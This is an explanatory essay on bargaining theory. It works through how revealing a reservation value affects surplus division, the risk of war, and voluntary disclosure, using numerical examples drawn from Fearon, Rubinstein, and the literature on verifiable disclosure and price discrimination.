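# How full disclosure of reservation values invites exploitation in bargaining

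## Walk-away points, private information and the cost of failing to agree

A reservation value, or walk-away point, is the worst settlement that a party to a negotiation would still accept instead of no agreement. Buyers, sellers, litigants, trade unions, governments on the edge of war and computer programs that bargain for their owners all have one. Negotiators usually keep it secret, because a counterpart who learns it can offer exactly that settlement. But when both sides hide their reservation values, they can miss a deal that would have suited both, and in the worst case they fight over something they could have divided. Full disclosure could prevent these failures, but it could also expose the parties to exploitation.

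### An ordinary sale

The owner of a second-hand piano would rather keep it than sell it for less than 600. A buyer can get an equally good one from a dealer for 900, so she will pay the owner up to that. Their reservation values, the worst prices they would accept, are the owner's minimum of 600 and the buyer's maximum of 900. If they trade, they are together 300 better off than if they walk away. This joint gain is called the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. At 650 the buyer gets 250 of the 300, and at 850 she gets 50.

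Each of them knows only one of the two numbers. The visitor's limit is her private information, meaning a fact relevant to the bargain that she knows and the owner does not. An owner who overestimates her limit may hold out for 950, and if she leaves, the whole 300 is lost.

The visitor might be someone who would pay up to 700, someone who would pay up to 900, and so on. Game theorists call each possible version of an agent, given its private information, a type. In the standard set-up, which *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also uses, the players' types are drawn at random from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only its own type. So the owner doesn't know which type of visitor has walked in but does know how common each type is. In practice people can easily be wrong about these odds, but assuming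 that they know them means any failure to agree comes from not knowing the other player's type rather than from misjudging the odds.

### A dispute that can end in a fight

If a buyer and seller fail to agree, each keeps what they have. When failing to agree leads to a lawsuit, a strike or a war, each side's walk-away point depends on how well it expects to do in that conflict.

Suppose that agents A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has a one-half chance of winning the whole prize. Fighting costs A 10, and both of them know this. It costs B an amount c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, and only B knows its value. Each agent values a gamble at its average payoff.

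A fight is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A, so A will accept no share below 40. It is worth 50 − c to B, so B's reservation value is r = 50 − c, which lies between 10 and 50. Together they would get 40 + r from fighting and 100 from settling, so the surplus from settling is 60 − r. This equals 10 + c, their combined cost of fighting. Any settlement that gives B more than r and less than 60 leaves both better off than fighting.

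| B's cost of fighting, c | B's reservation value, r | Surplus from settling, 60 − r | Shares for B that both prefer to a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | between 50 and 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | between 40 and 60 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | between 30 and 60 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | between 20 and 60 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | between 10 and 60 |

If a fight would hurt B more, the two sides together have more to gain from a settlement, but B can insist on less. B therefore has more reason to hide how much a breakdown would hurt it.

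Every row of the table contains a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting, yet A and B can still fight. Suppose c is 4, so r is 46, and A, who cannot see this, offers B 30. B refuses because fighting is worth 46 to it. On average, A then gets 40 and B gets 46, and the fight uses up the other 14 of the prize's value. An even split would have left A better off by 10 and B by 4.

### The puzzle of costly fights

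Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this waste the central question about war. Both governments know beforehand that they will pay for the fighting, so Fearon asked why they do not agree on the likely result and keep the money. Many scholars had thought it enough to show that a government expected to gain more from a war than it would cost, but Fearon argued that this does not explain why the two sides fail to settle.

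Fearon's illustration is close to the running example. Two players can split $100 if they agree on how, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, suppose A wins with probability p, and war costs A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize. A then prefers peace if its share is above p − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c_B. Fearon called the interval between these points the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

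The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon considered mild. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. And the prize must be divisible. Two princes cannot share a throne, and a dispute over the Spanish throne did set off the Franco-Prussian war, but Fearon argued that states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done with construction contracts. He suspected that when states do none of these things, the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself.

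The idea was not wholly new. Baliga and Sjostrom, writing on the rationalist approach to war, quote Brito and Intriligator, who had observed in 1985 that both parties would usually do better if the expected loser paid the expected winner instead of fighting. Fearon pointed out that lawyers and economists had reached the same question by asking why anybody pays for a trial when the parties could settle out of court. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome between parties with partly shared interests that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else, which includes lawsuits and overfishing as well as wars. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply Fearon's puzzle to AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, asking why intelligent, rational actors would leave themselves all worse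 off than they could be.

One of the two answers that Fearon considered sound is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Even when both states are fully informed, a declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it will have to accept once the other is stronger. Powell (2006) traced disputes over indivisible prizes to the same inability to commit, and thought that explanations based on commitment problems might overcome some limitations of those based on information. So revealing a reservation value can help keep the peace only when the dispute comes from what the two sides do not know about each other.

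Fearon's other answer is that private information causes fights when it comes with a reason to misrepresent it. The private fact may concern strength. In his $100 game, if each player is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Fearon argued, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, that two fully rational players with the same information would have to agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other does not. The private fact may instead concern willingness to fight, meaning how much a side cares about the prize relative to the cost of fighting, as in the running example, where A and B agree that the odds are even and only c is hidden.

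Private information about resolve seems to be more common in practice than private information about strength. If rational leaders often lacked facts about the enemy's strength, records of crises should show them becoming less confident of victory when the enemy stood firm. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this, but he found that leaders very commonly revised their view of the other side's resolve.

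### Why B's word is not enough

Missing information alone does not explain a fight, since one side could ask the other. Fearon asked why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British and Russian governments what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

In the running example, suppose A asks and B replies, "I would fight hard; fighting costs me nothing." If this is true, B's reservation value is 50. But if A believes the reply and raises its offer to just above 50, a B whose cost is 40, and who would have settled for anything above 10, does best to give the same reply and collect the same offer. So does every B in between. Since they all give the same reply, A can't tell them apart and has no reason to change its offer, so the strongest B gains nothing by telling the truth.

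Fearon proved a version of this. In his model, B can announce anything without penalty before A chooses its demand. In every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own) where A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. He conjectured that random demands would not alter the result but could not prove it. The result applies to a single encounter in which A makes one demand. Fearon noted that such announcements do affect the outcome in some other bargaining settings, and that agents who meet repeatedly can build a reputation worth protecting.

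In the crisis of July 1914, Germany had reason to doubt a sincere Russian warning. On 18 July Jagow, the German foreign secretary, cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but a Russia with no intention of fighting would also have had reason to issue the warning. Historians still argue over why the war began, and one important school holds that leaders wanted it, so the episode illustrates how private information can hinder agreement but does not prove that this was decisive in 1914.

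A government can make its claims of resolve more credible by mobilising troops, building weapons, signing an alliance, or committing itself so publicly that backing down would be humiliating at home. Such steps inform the other side only if a less resolute government would be unwilling to take them, and steps that create a real danger of war are the surest way to deter a bluffer. Fearon concludes that rational states may have to risk war to show that they are willing to fight.

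### Proof, and the forms it can take

Verifiable disclosure seems to be a less wasteful way out. It means revealing a fact with proof, as with audited accounts or inspections, so that one can stay silent but cannot lie. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) models it by letting an agent present any set of types that includes its own.

Let B's cost be 12, so that r is 38. Without proof, B can claim any reservation value it likes, 48 or 50 included. With proof its choice is narrower:

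- Full disclosure proves that r is exactly 38.
- Partial disclosure proves only a range or a single fact. B can prove that r is at least 35, or that it lies between 30 and 40. It cannot prove that r is at least 40, because that is false.
- Silence amounts to proving that r lies between 10 and 50, which A knew already, although A may still draw its own conclusions from B's having chosen to say no more.

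B can disclose the fact unconditionally, leaving A free to use it as it pleases, or conditionally, revealing it only to a counterpart already bound to a stated agreement or use of it. For instance, A might first bind itself to split evenly whatever surplus B proves. With r at 38 the surplus is 22, so B would receive 49 and A 51, each 11 above its walk-away value. This works only if A can make a promise that it cannot later escape and that B can check. DiGiovanni and Clifton judged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet had the means to make such promises in the strong form their theory needs.

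### The case for telling, and three reasons to refuse

If B can prove its cost at no expense, A can make an offer it knows B will accept, and the fight that private information might have caused does not happen. In Fearon's model, two sides that know all the payoffs never go to war. A fight wastes between 10 and 50 of a prize of 100, so avoiding one seems a strong reason to disclose.

A settlement saves the surplus but does not guarantee B any particular share of it. Once B has disclosed everything, A can exploit its freedom to act on B's number and leave B worse off than if B had kept quiet. The usual account of exploitation does not quite cover this case, because neither side then knows more than the other. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents that deal with one another, an agent exploits an information asymmetry when it profits from facts that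 others lack and leaves them, or the group, worse off than they would have been without its advantage. If B hid a high cost and held out for 50, it might fit that description.

Full disclosure can expose B to exploitation in several ways. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer (a final offer that B can only accept or reject, with rejection ending the negotiation), it can offer the least B would accept and keep the rest of the surplus. If A learns which harm B could least bear, it can tailor a threat (a conditional promise to do harm that A would not otherwise choose to do) to that weakness. If the evidence that proves B's strength also shows where B is vulnerable, as when foreign inspectors tour an army's defences, A can attack the weak point.

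## How a known walk-away point is pushed to indifference

In the dispute over the prize of 100, suppose A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer and the two fight if B refuses. If A knows B's reservation value r, it has no reason to offer more than r, except perhaps a penny to break the tie. When r is 20, A offers 20 and keeps 80. Settling saves 40 compared with a fight, and A gets all of it, while B is as well off as if it had fought.

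Fearon reached the same result in his model, where one state seizes part of what is in dispute and its rival must either fight or accept the loss. When both know all the payoffs, the first state does best by taking the most its rival will accept without fighting. All this assumes that B cares only about what it ends up with; an agent known to refuse unfair offers as a policy would change A's problem.

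### When A has to guess

If B keeps r secret, A knows only that r is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10 to 50. Call A's offer x. The types of B with r below x accept, and they make up a fraction (x − 10)/40 of the whole range. Each acceptance gives A 100 − x, which is 60 − x more than the 40 it gets from a fight. A's average payoff is therefore

40 + (60 − x)(x − 10)/40.

Raising the offer x by 1 wins over another one-fortieth of the types, and A gains 60 − x from each. But A also gives up 1 more to every type that would have accepted anyway. The two effects balance when 60 − x equals x − 10, so A's best offer is 35, which gives it 55.6 on average. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) solve the general problem with evenly spread costs, and their formula also gives B 0.35 of the prize with the numbers used here.

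Offering 35 is a gamble for A, because the types with r above 35, whose fighting costs are below 15, refuse it, and they are 37.5% of the total. A would offer more if a fight would hurt it more. If A's own cost were 20 instead of 10, it would offer 40, and at a cost of 40 or more it would offer 50 and run no risk. Fearon found that under very broad conditions an uninformed state with fairly low costs of its own will accept some chance of war. In January 1778 Joseph of Austria sent troops into Bavaria, expecting that Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight. Frederick did fight, and the War of the Bavarian Succession followed.

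The trade-off is easier to see with only two possible types, a case that Baliga and Sjöström also work through. Let B's cost be either 5 or 35, so that r is 45 or 15. Both types accept an offer of 45, which leaves A with 55 for certain. An offer of 15 leaves A with 85 if B is the weaker type, but leads to a fight that leaves A with 40 if B is the stronger type. The low offer gives A more on average when the chance of facing the weaker type is above one-third. It risks a wasteful war, but the safe offer gives the weaker type 30 more than it needs. Baliga and Sjöström show that A can't do better with any other procedure, even one with a mediator, as long as B cannot prove its cost and is always free to fight.

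### What each type of B would lose

When reservation values are secret, types with r below 35 get 35 − r more than they would have settled for. This surplus is their information rent, which they get because the other side does not know r, and full disclosure eliminates it.

| B's reservation value, r | B's payoff if r is secret | B's payoff if A knows r | B's change from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
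| 10 | 35 | 10 | −25 |
| 20 | 35 | 20 | −15 |
| 30 | 35 | 30 | −5 |
| 40 | 40 (after a fight) | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 (after a fight) | 50 | 0 |

The stronger types avoid a war by disclosing but are no better off, because A offers them exactly what the war would have been worth to them. Disclosure therefore leaves most types worse off and none better off.

B does at least as well by staying silent as by disclosing fully, whatever A concludes from the silence. Even if A took silence as a sign of weakness and cut its offer to 12, B could still fight and get at least r, which is all that full disclosure would bring. Proving only a range can do better, as discussed in the next section.

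Averaged over all types, secrecy gives A 55.6 and B 37.8, and the remaining 6.6 is lost to fighting. B's figure is its average reservation value of 30 plus an average rent of 7.8. Disclosure raises A to 70 and lowers B to 30. The total rises by 6.6 because all fighting ends, but A gains 14.4 while B loses 7.8. A could compensate B in full and still be 6.6 ahead, but nothing obliges it to once it knows B's reservation value. If B had to choose between disclosure and secrecy before learning its own cost, it would choose secrecy, because it would expect 37.8 rather than 30.

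Economists have long predicted that an informed party can take most of the surplus with take-it-or-leave-it offers. *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites this prediction, but the AI agents in its tests did the opposite.

### Making an offer final

The argument so far rests on the strong assumption that A's offer is final. Suppose B refuses 35. A now knows that r lies between 35 and 50, and if it raised its offer to 50, B would accept and A would get 50 instead of the 40 it gets from fighting. But if B expects this second offer, even a B with r = 10 will refuse the first one. The same problem arises when A knows r exactly. B can turn down an offer of 10 and ask for 45, and A would do better to agree than to fight. To push B down to r, A needs a way to commit to not improving its offer.

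One way to push an opponent to its walk-away point is to act first and leave it to start the fight. Joseph's troops were already in Bavaria, so Frederick had to choose between war and accepting the occupation. Baliga and Sjöström, following the economist Thomas Schelling, give the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe after 1945 as another example. The Soviet promise to defend the territory was believable because the Soviet Union could not have retreated without a huge loss of prestige.

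Schelling described how two hagglers who know each other's true limits each try to be first with a firm offer. Whoever succeeds wins, because the other does better to accept than to walk away. If they bargain by letter, though, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Disclosure is supposed to prevent such breakdowns, but it can lead to them by starting a race to commit.

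Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, doubt that bargainers can often commit themselves to a final offer. The other side can dismiss such talk as bluster unless carrying out the threat would be in the speaker's interest. The paper also leaves out models in which one side makes all the offers, since these give that side all the bargaining power.

If B made the final offer instead, it would offer A 40, which everyone knows is A's reservation value, and keep 60. It would do this whatever its own r was, so it could publish r in advance and lose nothing.

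### Dividing the surplus evenly

Many people would say the fair outcome lies between these extremes, with each side getting its reservation value plus half the surplus. John Nash's theory of bargaining leads to the same division. It selects the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over walking away, here (60 − x)(x − r), which is greatest at x = 30 + r/2.

If A learns r and then splits the surplus evenly, a B with r = 10 gets 35, a B with r = 30 gets 45, and a B with r = 50 gets 55. Under secrecy with a final offer from A, the same three types got 35, 35 and 50. The weakest type gets the same as before, and every other type gets more. B's average rises from 37.8 to 45.

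Half the surplus is the smallest share that ensures no type of B loses by disclosing. If A gave B only a quarter, types with r above about 27 would gain from disclosing, but weaker types would lose because they earned larger rents under secrecy. On average, B gains if it gets more than about 26% of the surplus. Disclosure can therefore benefit B even if A gives it less than half, provided B doesn't yet know that it is one of the weak types.

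A has less reason to like this arrangement. It averages 55 under an even split, slightly below the 55.6 it gets by making a final offer without knowing r. Once A knows r, a final offer would bring it 70.

Baliga and Sjöström also describe a way to keep the peace without any disclosure. A mediator proposes to divide the whole prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning, which here means 50 each. A prefers 50 to the 40 it gets from fighting, and no type of B has a reservation value above 50, so both sides can accept without A learning r. A would still rather make a final offer if it can, because its expected payoff from doing so is 55.6. In this example, B's secret leads to war only because A can make its offer final and prefers to take the risk.

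This remedy works because the hidden fact is B's cost of fighting. If B's strength were hidden instead, the mediator would not know the right proportion. Suppose B is equally likely to be a strong type that wins 80% of the time or a weak type that wins 40%, and fighting costs each side 5. Baliga and Sjöström's result then implies that war must break out at least one time in three, however the two negotiate. A strong B will not accept less than 75, and a weak B will claim to be strong if that gets it 75 without risk. No mediator can rule out such wars while B's strength stays hidden, but proof of strength could end them.

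### Offers and counteroffers

In most negotiations, no one is designated to make the final offer. Ariel Rubinstein analysed this situation in 1982 with a model in which two players take turns proposing a division, one proposal per round, until one accepts the other's proposal. The number of rounds is unlimited, and each player values a sum received one round later at only a fraction δ of the same sum now.

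Suppose the proposer expects to keep a share s. The responder could refuse, wait a round, and become the proposer, which is worth δs today. The proposer must therefore offer δs and keeps 1 − δs. Setting this equal to s gives s = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 of the 100 and the responder 47.4. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out, and that the players agree immediately.

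As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the shares approach 50 each. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, treats Nash's and Rubinstein's arguments as two separate justifications for an even split. But if B is less patient and discounts the future at three times A's rate, B's share falls to a quarter.

Suppose either player can refuse an offer and fight instead. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that when the players are equally patient, the chance to fight has no effect on the deal if fighting is worth less to a player than the share it would get by continuing to talk. This is the outside-option principle. If A knows r is 20 and offers 20, B refuses and makes a counteroffer, because it expects about 50 from further talks. A could threaten to fight, but fighting is worth 40 to A, and A also expects about 50 from talking. When rounds are short, practically every type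 of B in the running example gets about 50, and A gains nothing by knowing which type it faces.

The principle protects B only while r is below the ordinary share. If B instead wins 60% of the time and pays 5 to fight, its reservation value is 55 and A's is 30. A then offers exactly 55 and keeps the entire surplus of 15, even though it cannot make a final offer. Impatience has a similar effect. If B's ordinary share is only 25 and A knows that r is 30, B gets exactly 30. The more impatient B is, the more types get only their reservation value, and in the limit the result is the same as with a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

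Economists often used to put the walk-away payoff straight into Nash's formula, which gives 30 + r/2, so every change in r affects the deal. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this prediction against the outside-option principle in the laboratory, and the principle did well. The outside-option principle seems to suit situations where a fight happens only if somebody chooses it, since an unattractive fight should not then affect the deal. Nash's formula seems to suit talks that can collapse into a fight by accident. How badly each side would fare in a fight then matters throughout, and a B with a low r has more to lose by letting the talks drag on.

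The principle also depends on when a player may walk out. In the version above, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has one more chance to propose something better. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein cite work by Avner Shaked on fast telephone markets, where a player can leave as soon as the other refuses an offer. Several outcomes are then possible, and in some of them a player can credibly threaten to leave if the other refuses.

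Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, found a further weakness in the principle. In their model, a seller can trade with either of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 30 and everyone is patient, the principle predicts a price of 50. This prediction holds when strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining. When they can also depend on what happened earlier, any price from 50 to 100 is possible, and so are costly delays.

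Even so, the models agree on how much A's knowledge of r is worth under different procedures:

| How A and B bargain | Does A know r? | A's average | B's average | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes a final offer | No | 55.6 | 37.8 | 37.5% |
| A makes a final offer | Yes | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| They split the surplus evenly | Yes | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| They alternate offers, with equal patience and short rounds | Yes | about 50 | about 50 | 0 |
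| B makes a final offer | Yes or no | 40 | 60 | 0 |

A gets 70 only when it knows r and can make its offer final, so exploiting B's walk-away point requires both knowledge and bargaining power. B controls only whether A knows r, and once it has proved r, it cannot undo the disclosure if A later finds a way to make a final offer.

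## Why agents reveal some facts voluntarily and keep others back

According to a well-known argument in economics, agents who can prove their private facts will often end up proving all of them, even agents who would be better off if nobody did. But no type of B gains by proving its exact reservation value to an A that can make a final offer, so we might expect every B to keep quiet. Whether agents disclose depends mostly on what the recipient does with the proof.

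### How silence unravels

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann quote the economist George Akerlof on car insurers that offered voluntary GPS tracking. Akerlof expected careful drivers to accept the tracker first, hoping for a lower premium. Insurers would then know that the remaining drivers were worse risks on average and charge them more. The higher premium would give moderately careful drivers a reason to accept the tracker that they didn't have at the start, and when they accepted it, the premium for the rest would go up again.

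Economists call this chain of inference unraveling and usually trace it to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

To see it in the dispute over the prize of 100, replace A's final offer with an arbitrator who gives B its reservation value plus half the surplus, which comes to 30 + r/2. If B proves r, the arbitrator uses that number. If B proves nothing, the arbitrator uses the average r of the types it expects to stay silent. Suppose it first expects all of them to stay silent:

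| Types that stay silent | Their average r | Award for silence | Types that do better by proving r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 | 30 | 45 | above 30 |
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 40 | above 20 |
| 10 to 20 | 15 | 37.5 | above 15 |
| 10 to 15 | 12.5 | 36.25 | above 12.5 |

The strongest B gets 55 by proving r and only 45 by staying silent, so it has the most to gain from proof. Once the strong types prove r, the average r among the silent types falls, and the next-strongest types prove theirs too. This continues until a silent B gets only 35, which is what the weakest type would get by proving that its r is 10. B and the arbitrator can both work out this outcome in advance, so the rounds don't have to take place.

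The weakest type gets 35 instead of the 45 it would have had if everyone had stayed silent. It cannot prevent this, because its silence helps it only while stronger types are silent too.

### What can stop the chain

This argument depends on proof being free. Suppose B must pay 2 for an audit. If B's r is 18, proving it leaves B with 39 − 2 = 37. If only the types below 18 stay silent, their average r is 14, and the award for silence is also 37. The chain of disclosure therefore stops at 18, and the fifth of types below it do not reveal r. Jovanovic analysed costly disclosure in 1982.

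The arbitrator must also know that B can produce proof. Dye (1985) studied what happens when the arbitrator doesn't know this. Suppose one B in nine has no evidence, whatever its r. A silent B may then be weak or may have nothing to show, so types below 20 that have evidence stay silent and pass as types that have none. The silent group's average r is 20, and the arbitrator awards a silent B 40, which is also what a B with r = 20 would get by disclosing. Some fighting returns, because a B with r = 45 and no evidence will refuse an award of 40.

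Recipients also have to interpret silence correctly, as Sheth (2019) points out in *Disclosure of information under competition*. If insurers didn't notice that drivers without trackers were worse risks, bad drivers could refuse the tracker and pay nothing extra.

Full disclosure is guaranteed only if the recipient also responds to every small improvement in the evidence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example, simplified here. A product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the buyer takes the premium version only if she expects quality of at least 0.75, and the seller profits only from that version. Suppose every seller with quality above 0.5 proves only that it is above 0.5. The average quality in this group is 0.75, so the buyer takes the premium version. A seller with quality 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, because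 he has already made the sale, and a seller with quality 0.6 would lose the sale by proving his exact quality. If the buyer could buy any fraction of the product, she would buy a little more from a seller who proved 0.9, so he would disclose his quality, and the sellers below him would then have reason to disclose theirs. Even in the all-or-nothing case, full disclosure by every seller remains a possible outcome.

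According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, agents that can verify one another's claims may still waste resources, partly because proof can be uncertain and take resources to produce. Proving strength may also reveal a weak point.

### Contests of effort

In the running example, each side wins a fight with probability one half whatever it does. In many fights, though, the odds depend on how much each side spends, and B's private fact may be how much it values the prize. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, study contests where the higher spender takes the prize and neither side gets its spending back. They find that a side deciding on its own whether to share this fact does better to keep it secret, whatever its rival does.

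To see the size of the loss under their formulas, suppose each side's value for the prize is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. A side that values it at 80 expects a profit of 32 if neither discloses. If it alone discloses, a rival who values the prize at less than about 29 gives up, but any other rival competes so hard that the disclosing side profits only when the rival gives up, and its expected profit falls to 22.9. A side that values the prize at 100 loses even more, as its expected profit falls from 50 to 36.8. The strongest types were the first to disclose in the arbitration example, but here, with evenly spread values, they have the most to lose from disclosing.

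By contrast, Kovenock and colleagues show that when both sides agree either to share their values or to keep them private, they expect the same profit either way. They spend less on average when they share (13.9 each instead of 16.7 with the numbers above), but the prize then sometimes goes to the side that values it less, which cancels the saving. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone discloses after learning their own value, because a rival would respond to silence by competing very aggressively. But each side is then indifferent between disclosing and not, so the equilibrium is fragile.

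Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, reach the opposite result for contests in which chance plays a part and one side is clearly the favourite. The weakest type of underdog proves its weakness so that the favourite will try less hard, the strongest type of favourite proves its strength to discourage the underdog, and the remaining types follow until nothing is hidden. If only one side has a secret, as in the dispute between A and B, the result holds even without a clear favourite. However, Ewerhart and Lareida also find that it may fail when the two sides' possible types are too similar, and in the Kovenock example both sides' types are drawn from the same range. Both models show how disclosure changes a fight, but neither includes bargaining beforehand, so they don't show how disclosure changes the terms on which the sides might avoid a fight.

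### Why the chain fails against a final offer

When A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a B that proves its exact r receives exactly r. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2023), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, study the same problem with a monopolist that sets a price for a customer who can first prove what the product is worth to her. If she proves that it is worth 80, the price is 80.

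A is like a monopolist setting a price. If B accepts an offer of x, A gains 60 − x compared with fighting, and this gain corresponds to the price. B accepts nothing below r, so the gain is at most 60 − r. A weak B has a lower r than a strong B, so it is like a customer willing to pay more.

Suppose B can either prove r exactly or say nothing. Ali and colleagues show that having this choice never makes a customer better off than having no means of proof, and their argument applies here too. Let x be A's offer to a silent B. Every type with r below x stays silent, because proof would bring it only r. If x were above 35, A would be paying more than it needs to, for the same reason as when r was secret, and would do better to offer 35. So B never gets an offer above 35 by staying silent or above r by proving r.

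Several outcomes are consistent with this. In one, nobody proves anything, A offers 35, and the types above 35 fight. In another, the types above 35 prove r and accept an offer of exactly r. This ends all the fighting and raises A's average from 55.6 to 62.2, but B's average stays at 37.8. In a third, A takes silence as a sign that r is 10 and offers 10. Every type then does at least as well by proving its r as by staying silent, and B's average falls to 30. All-or-nothing proof therefore cannot raise B's average and may lower it.

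### Proving a range

Now let B prove only which of three ranges contains its r.

| Range that B proves | Share of types | A's best offer | A's payoff | B's gain over secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 35 | 62.5% | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| 35 to 47.5 | 31.25% | 47.5 | 52.5 | up to 12.5 |
| 47.5 to 50 | 6.25% | 50 | 50 | up to 2.5 |

Each offer is the best A can make given what it knows, by the same calculation as when r was secret. In the first range, the gain and loss from raising an offer of x balance when 60 − x = x − 10, at 35, which is the top of the range. In the middle range they balance when 60 − x = x − 35, at 47.5, which is again the top. In the last range they would balance at 53.75, but every type accepts 50, so A offers no more than that.

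Under disclosure, unlike under secrecy, nobody fights. A averages 60.2 instead of 55.6, and B averages 39.8 instead of 37.8. No type of B is worse off, and most types above 35 are better off because A now offers them more than they would get by fighting.

No type of B can do better by proving something else. If r = 20, B gets 35, but would get only 20 by proving r exactly. It can't prove that it belongs to a higher range, because it doesn't. It could prove some other true range, say 15 to 30, but A would then assume the weakest type consistent with the proof and offer 15.

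The arbitration example unraveled because the strongest type in the silent group always gained by leaving it. In the first range here, the strongest type has r = 35. A offers 35 whether it knows that r is 35 or only that r lies between 10 and 35. The strongest type therefore gains nothing by proving its exact value, so it has no reason to leave the group and expose the weaker types.

The width of the ranges matters. If the first range ran from 10 to 40, A would still offer 35, and the types between 35 and 40 would fight. If it ran only from 10 to 30, A would offer 30 and the weak types would lose 5 each. Ali and colleagues therefore start with the most eager customers, make that group as wide as possible while the seller still prefers to sell to everyone in it, and repeat with whoever is left. In their simplest example, where a customer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to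 1, the groups are 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. The customer's average gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6 and the seller's profit from 1/4 to 1/3. In the dispute between A and B, no other division into ranges gives B a higher average than 39.8.

Much cruder evidence works almost as well. Suppose B can only ever prove that r is above 35, for example with a certificate that a fight would cost it less than 15. A offers 35 to a B without the certificate and 47.5 to a B with it. Only types with r above 47.5 still fight, and B's average is again 39.8 to one decimal place. Ali and colleagues compare such evidence to a student or senior citizen's card, which earns a discount because it marks the holder as someone unlikely to pay full price.

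| What B proves | A's average | B's average | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.6 | 37.8 | 37.5% |
| Its exact r, but only if r is above 35 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 |
| That r is above 35, if it is | 59.5 | 39.8 | 6.25% |
| Which of the three ranges contains r | 60.2 | 39.8 | 0 |
| Its exact r, always | 70 | 30 | 0 |

The gains vanish if proving anything costs B even a small amount. If B has r = 47.5, it receives 47.5 for proving the middle range, so after paying for the proof it ends up with less than it would get by fighting. When this type of B stops offering proof, the top of the range falls, A lowers its offer to match, and the next type has the same reason to stop. This continues until nobody proves anything. Ali and colleagues therefore suggest that an intermediary might need to handle disclosure at no charge to the customer.

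Uncertainty about whether B has evidence does much less harm. If B shows nothing, A can offer 35, which is A's best offer when it knows nothing about B. Weak types that have evidence get 35 anyway, so they gain nothing by pretending to have none.

### Who does the grouping

B can do better still if someone else sorts the types. In the version with two types, suppose r is equally likely to be 45 or 15. If A learns nothing, it offers 15, because the low offer is A's better choice whenever the chance of facing the weaker type is above one-third, and here it is one half. The stronger type fights, and on average A gets 62.5 and B gets 30.

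Suppose a mediator knows r and puts B into one of two groups. The first contains every strong B and a randomly chosen half of the weak ones, and the second contains the remaining weak ones. A third of the first group is weak, so A does just as well there by offering 45 as by offering 15. In the second group, A offers 15. If A offers 45 in the first group, nobody fights. A still averages 62.5 and B averages 37.5, so all the savings from peace go to B.

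If the mediator instead put each type in its own group, A would offer everyone r and average 70, and B would be back at 30. The total would still be 100. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved the general result for a monopolist and its customers. Any division of the gains can result from some grouping of customers, provided the seller earns at least what it would with no information and no customer pays more than the product is worth to her. In the running example with r spread from 10 to 50, a suitable grouping could give B an average of up to 44.4 and leave A at 55.6.

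B cannot reproduce this with its own proofs. A weak B in the second group would rather be in the first, so a random draw has to assign its group, and both sides have to trust the mediator to follow the rule. Ali and colleagues place verifiable disclosure between such a mediator and claims without proof.

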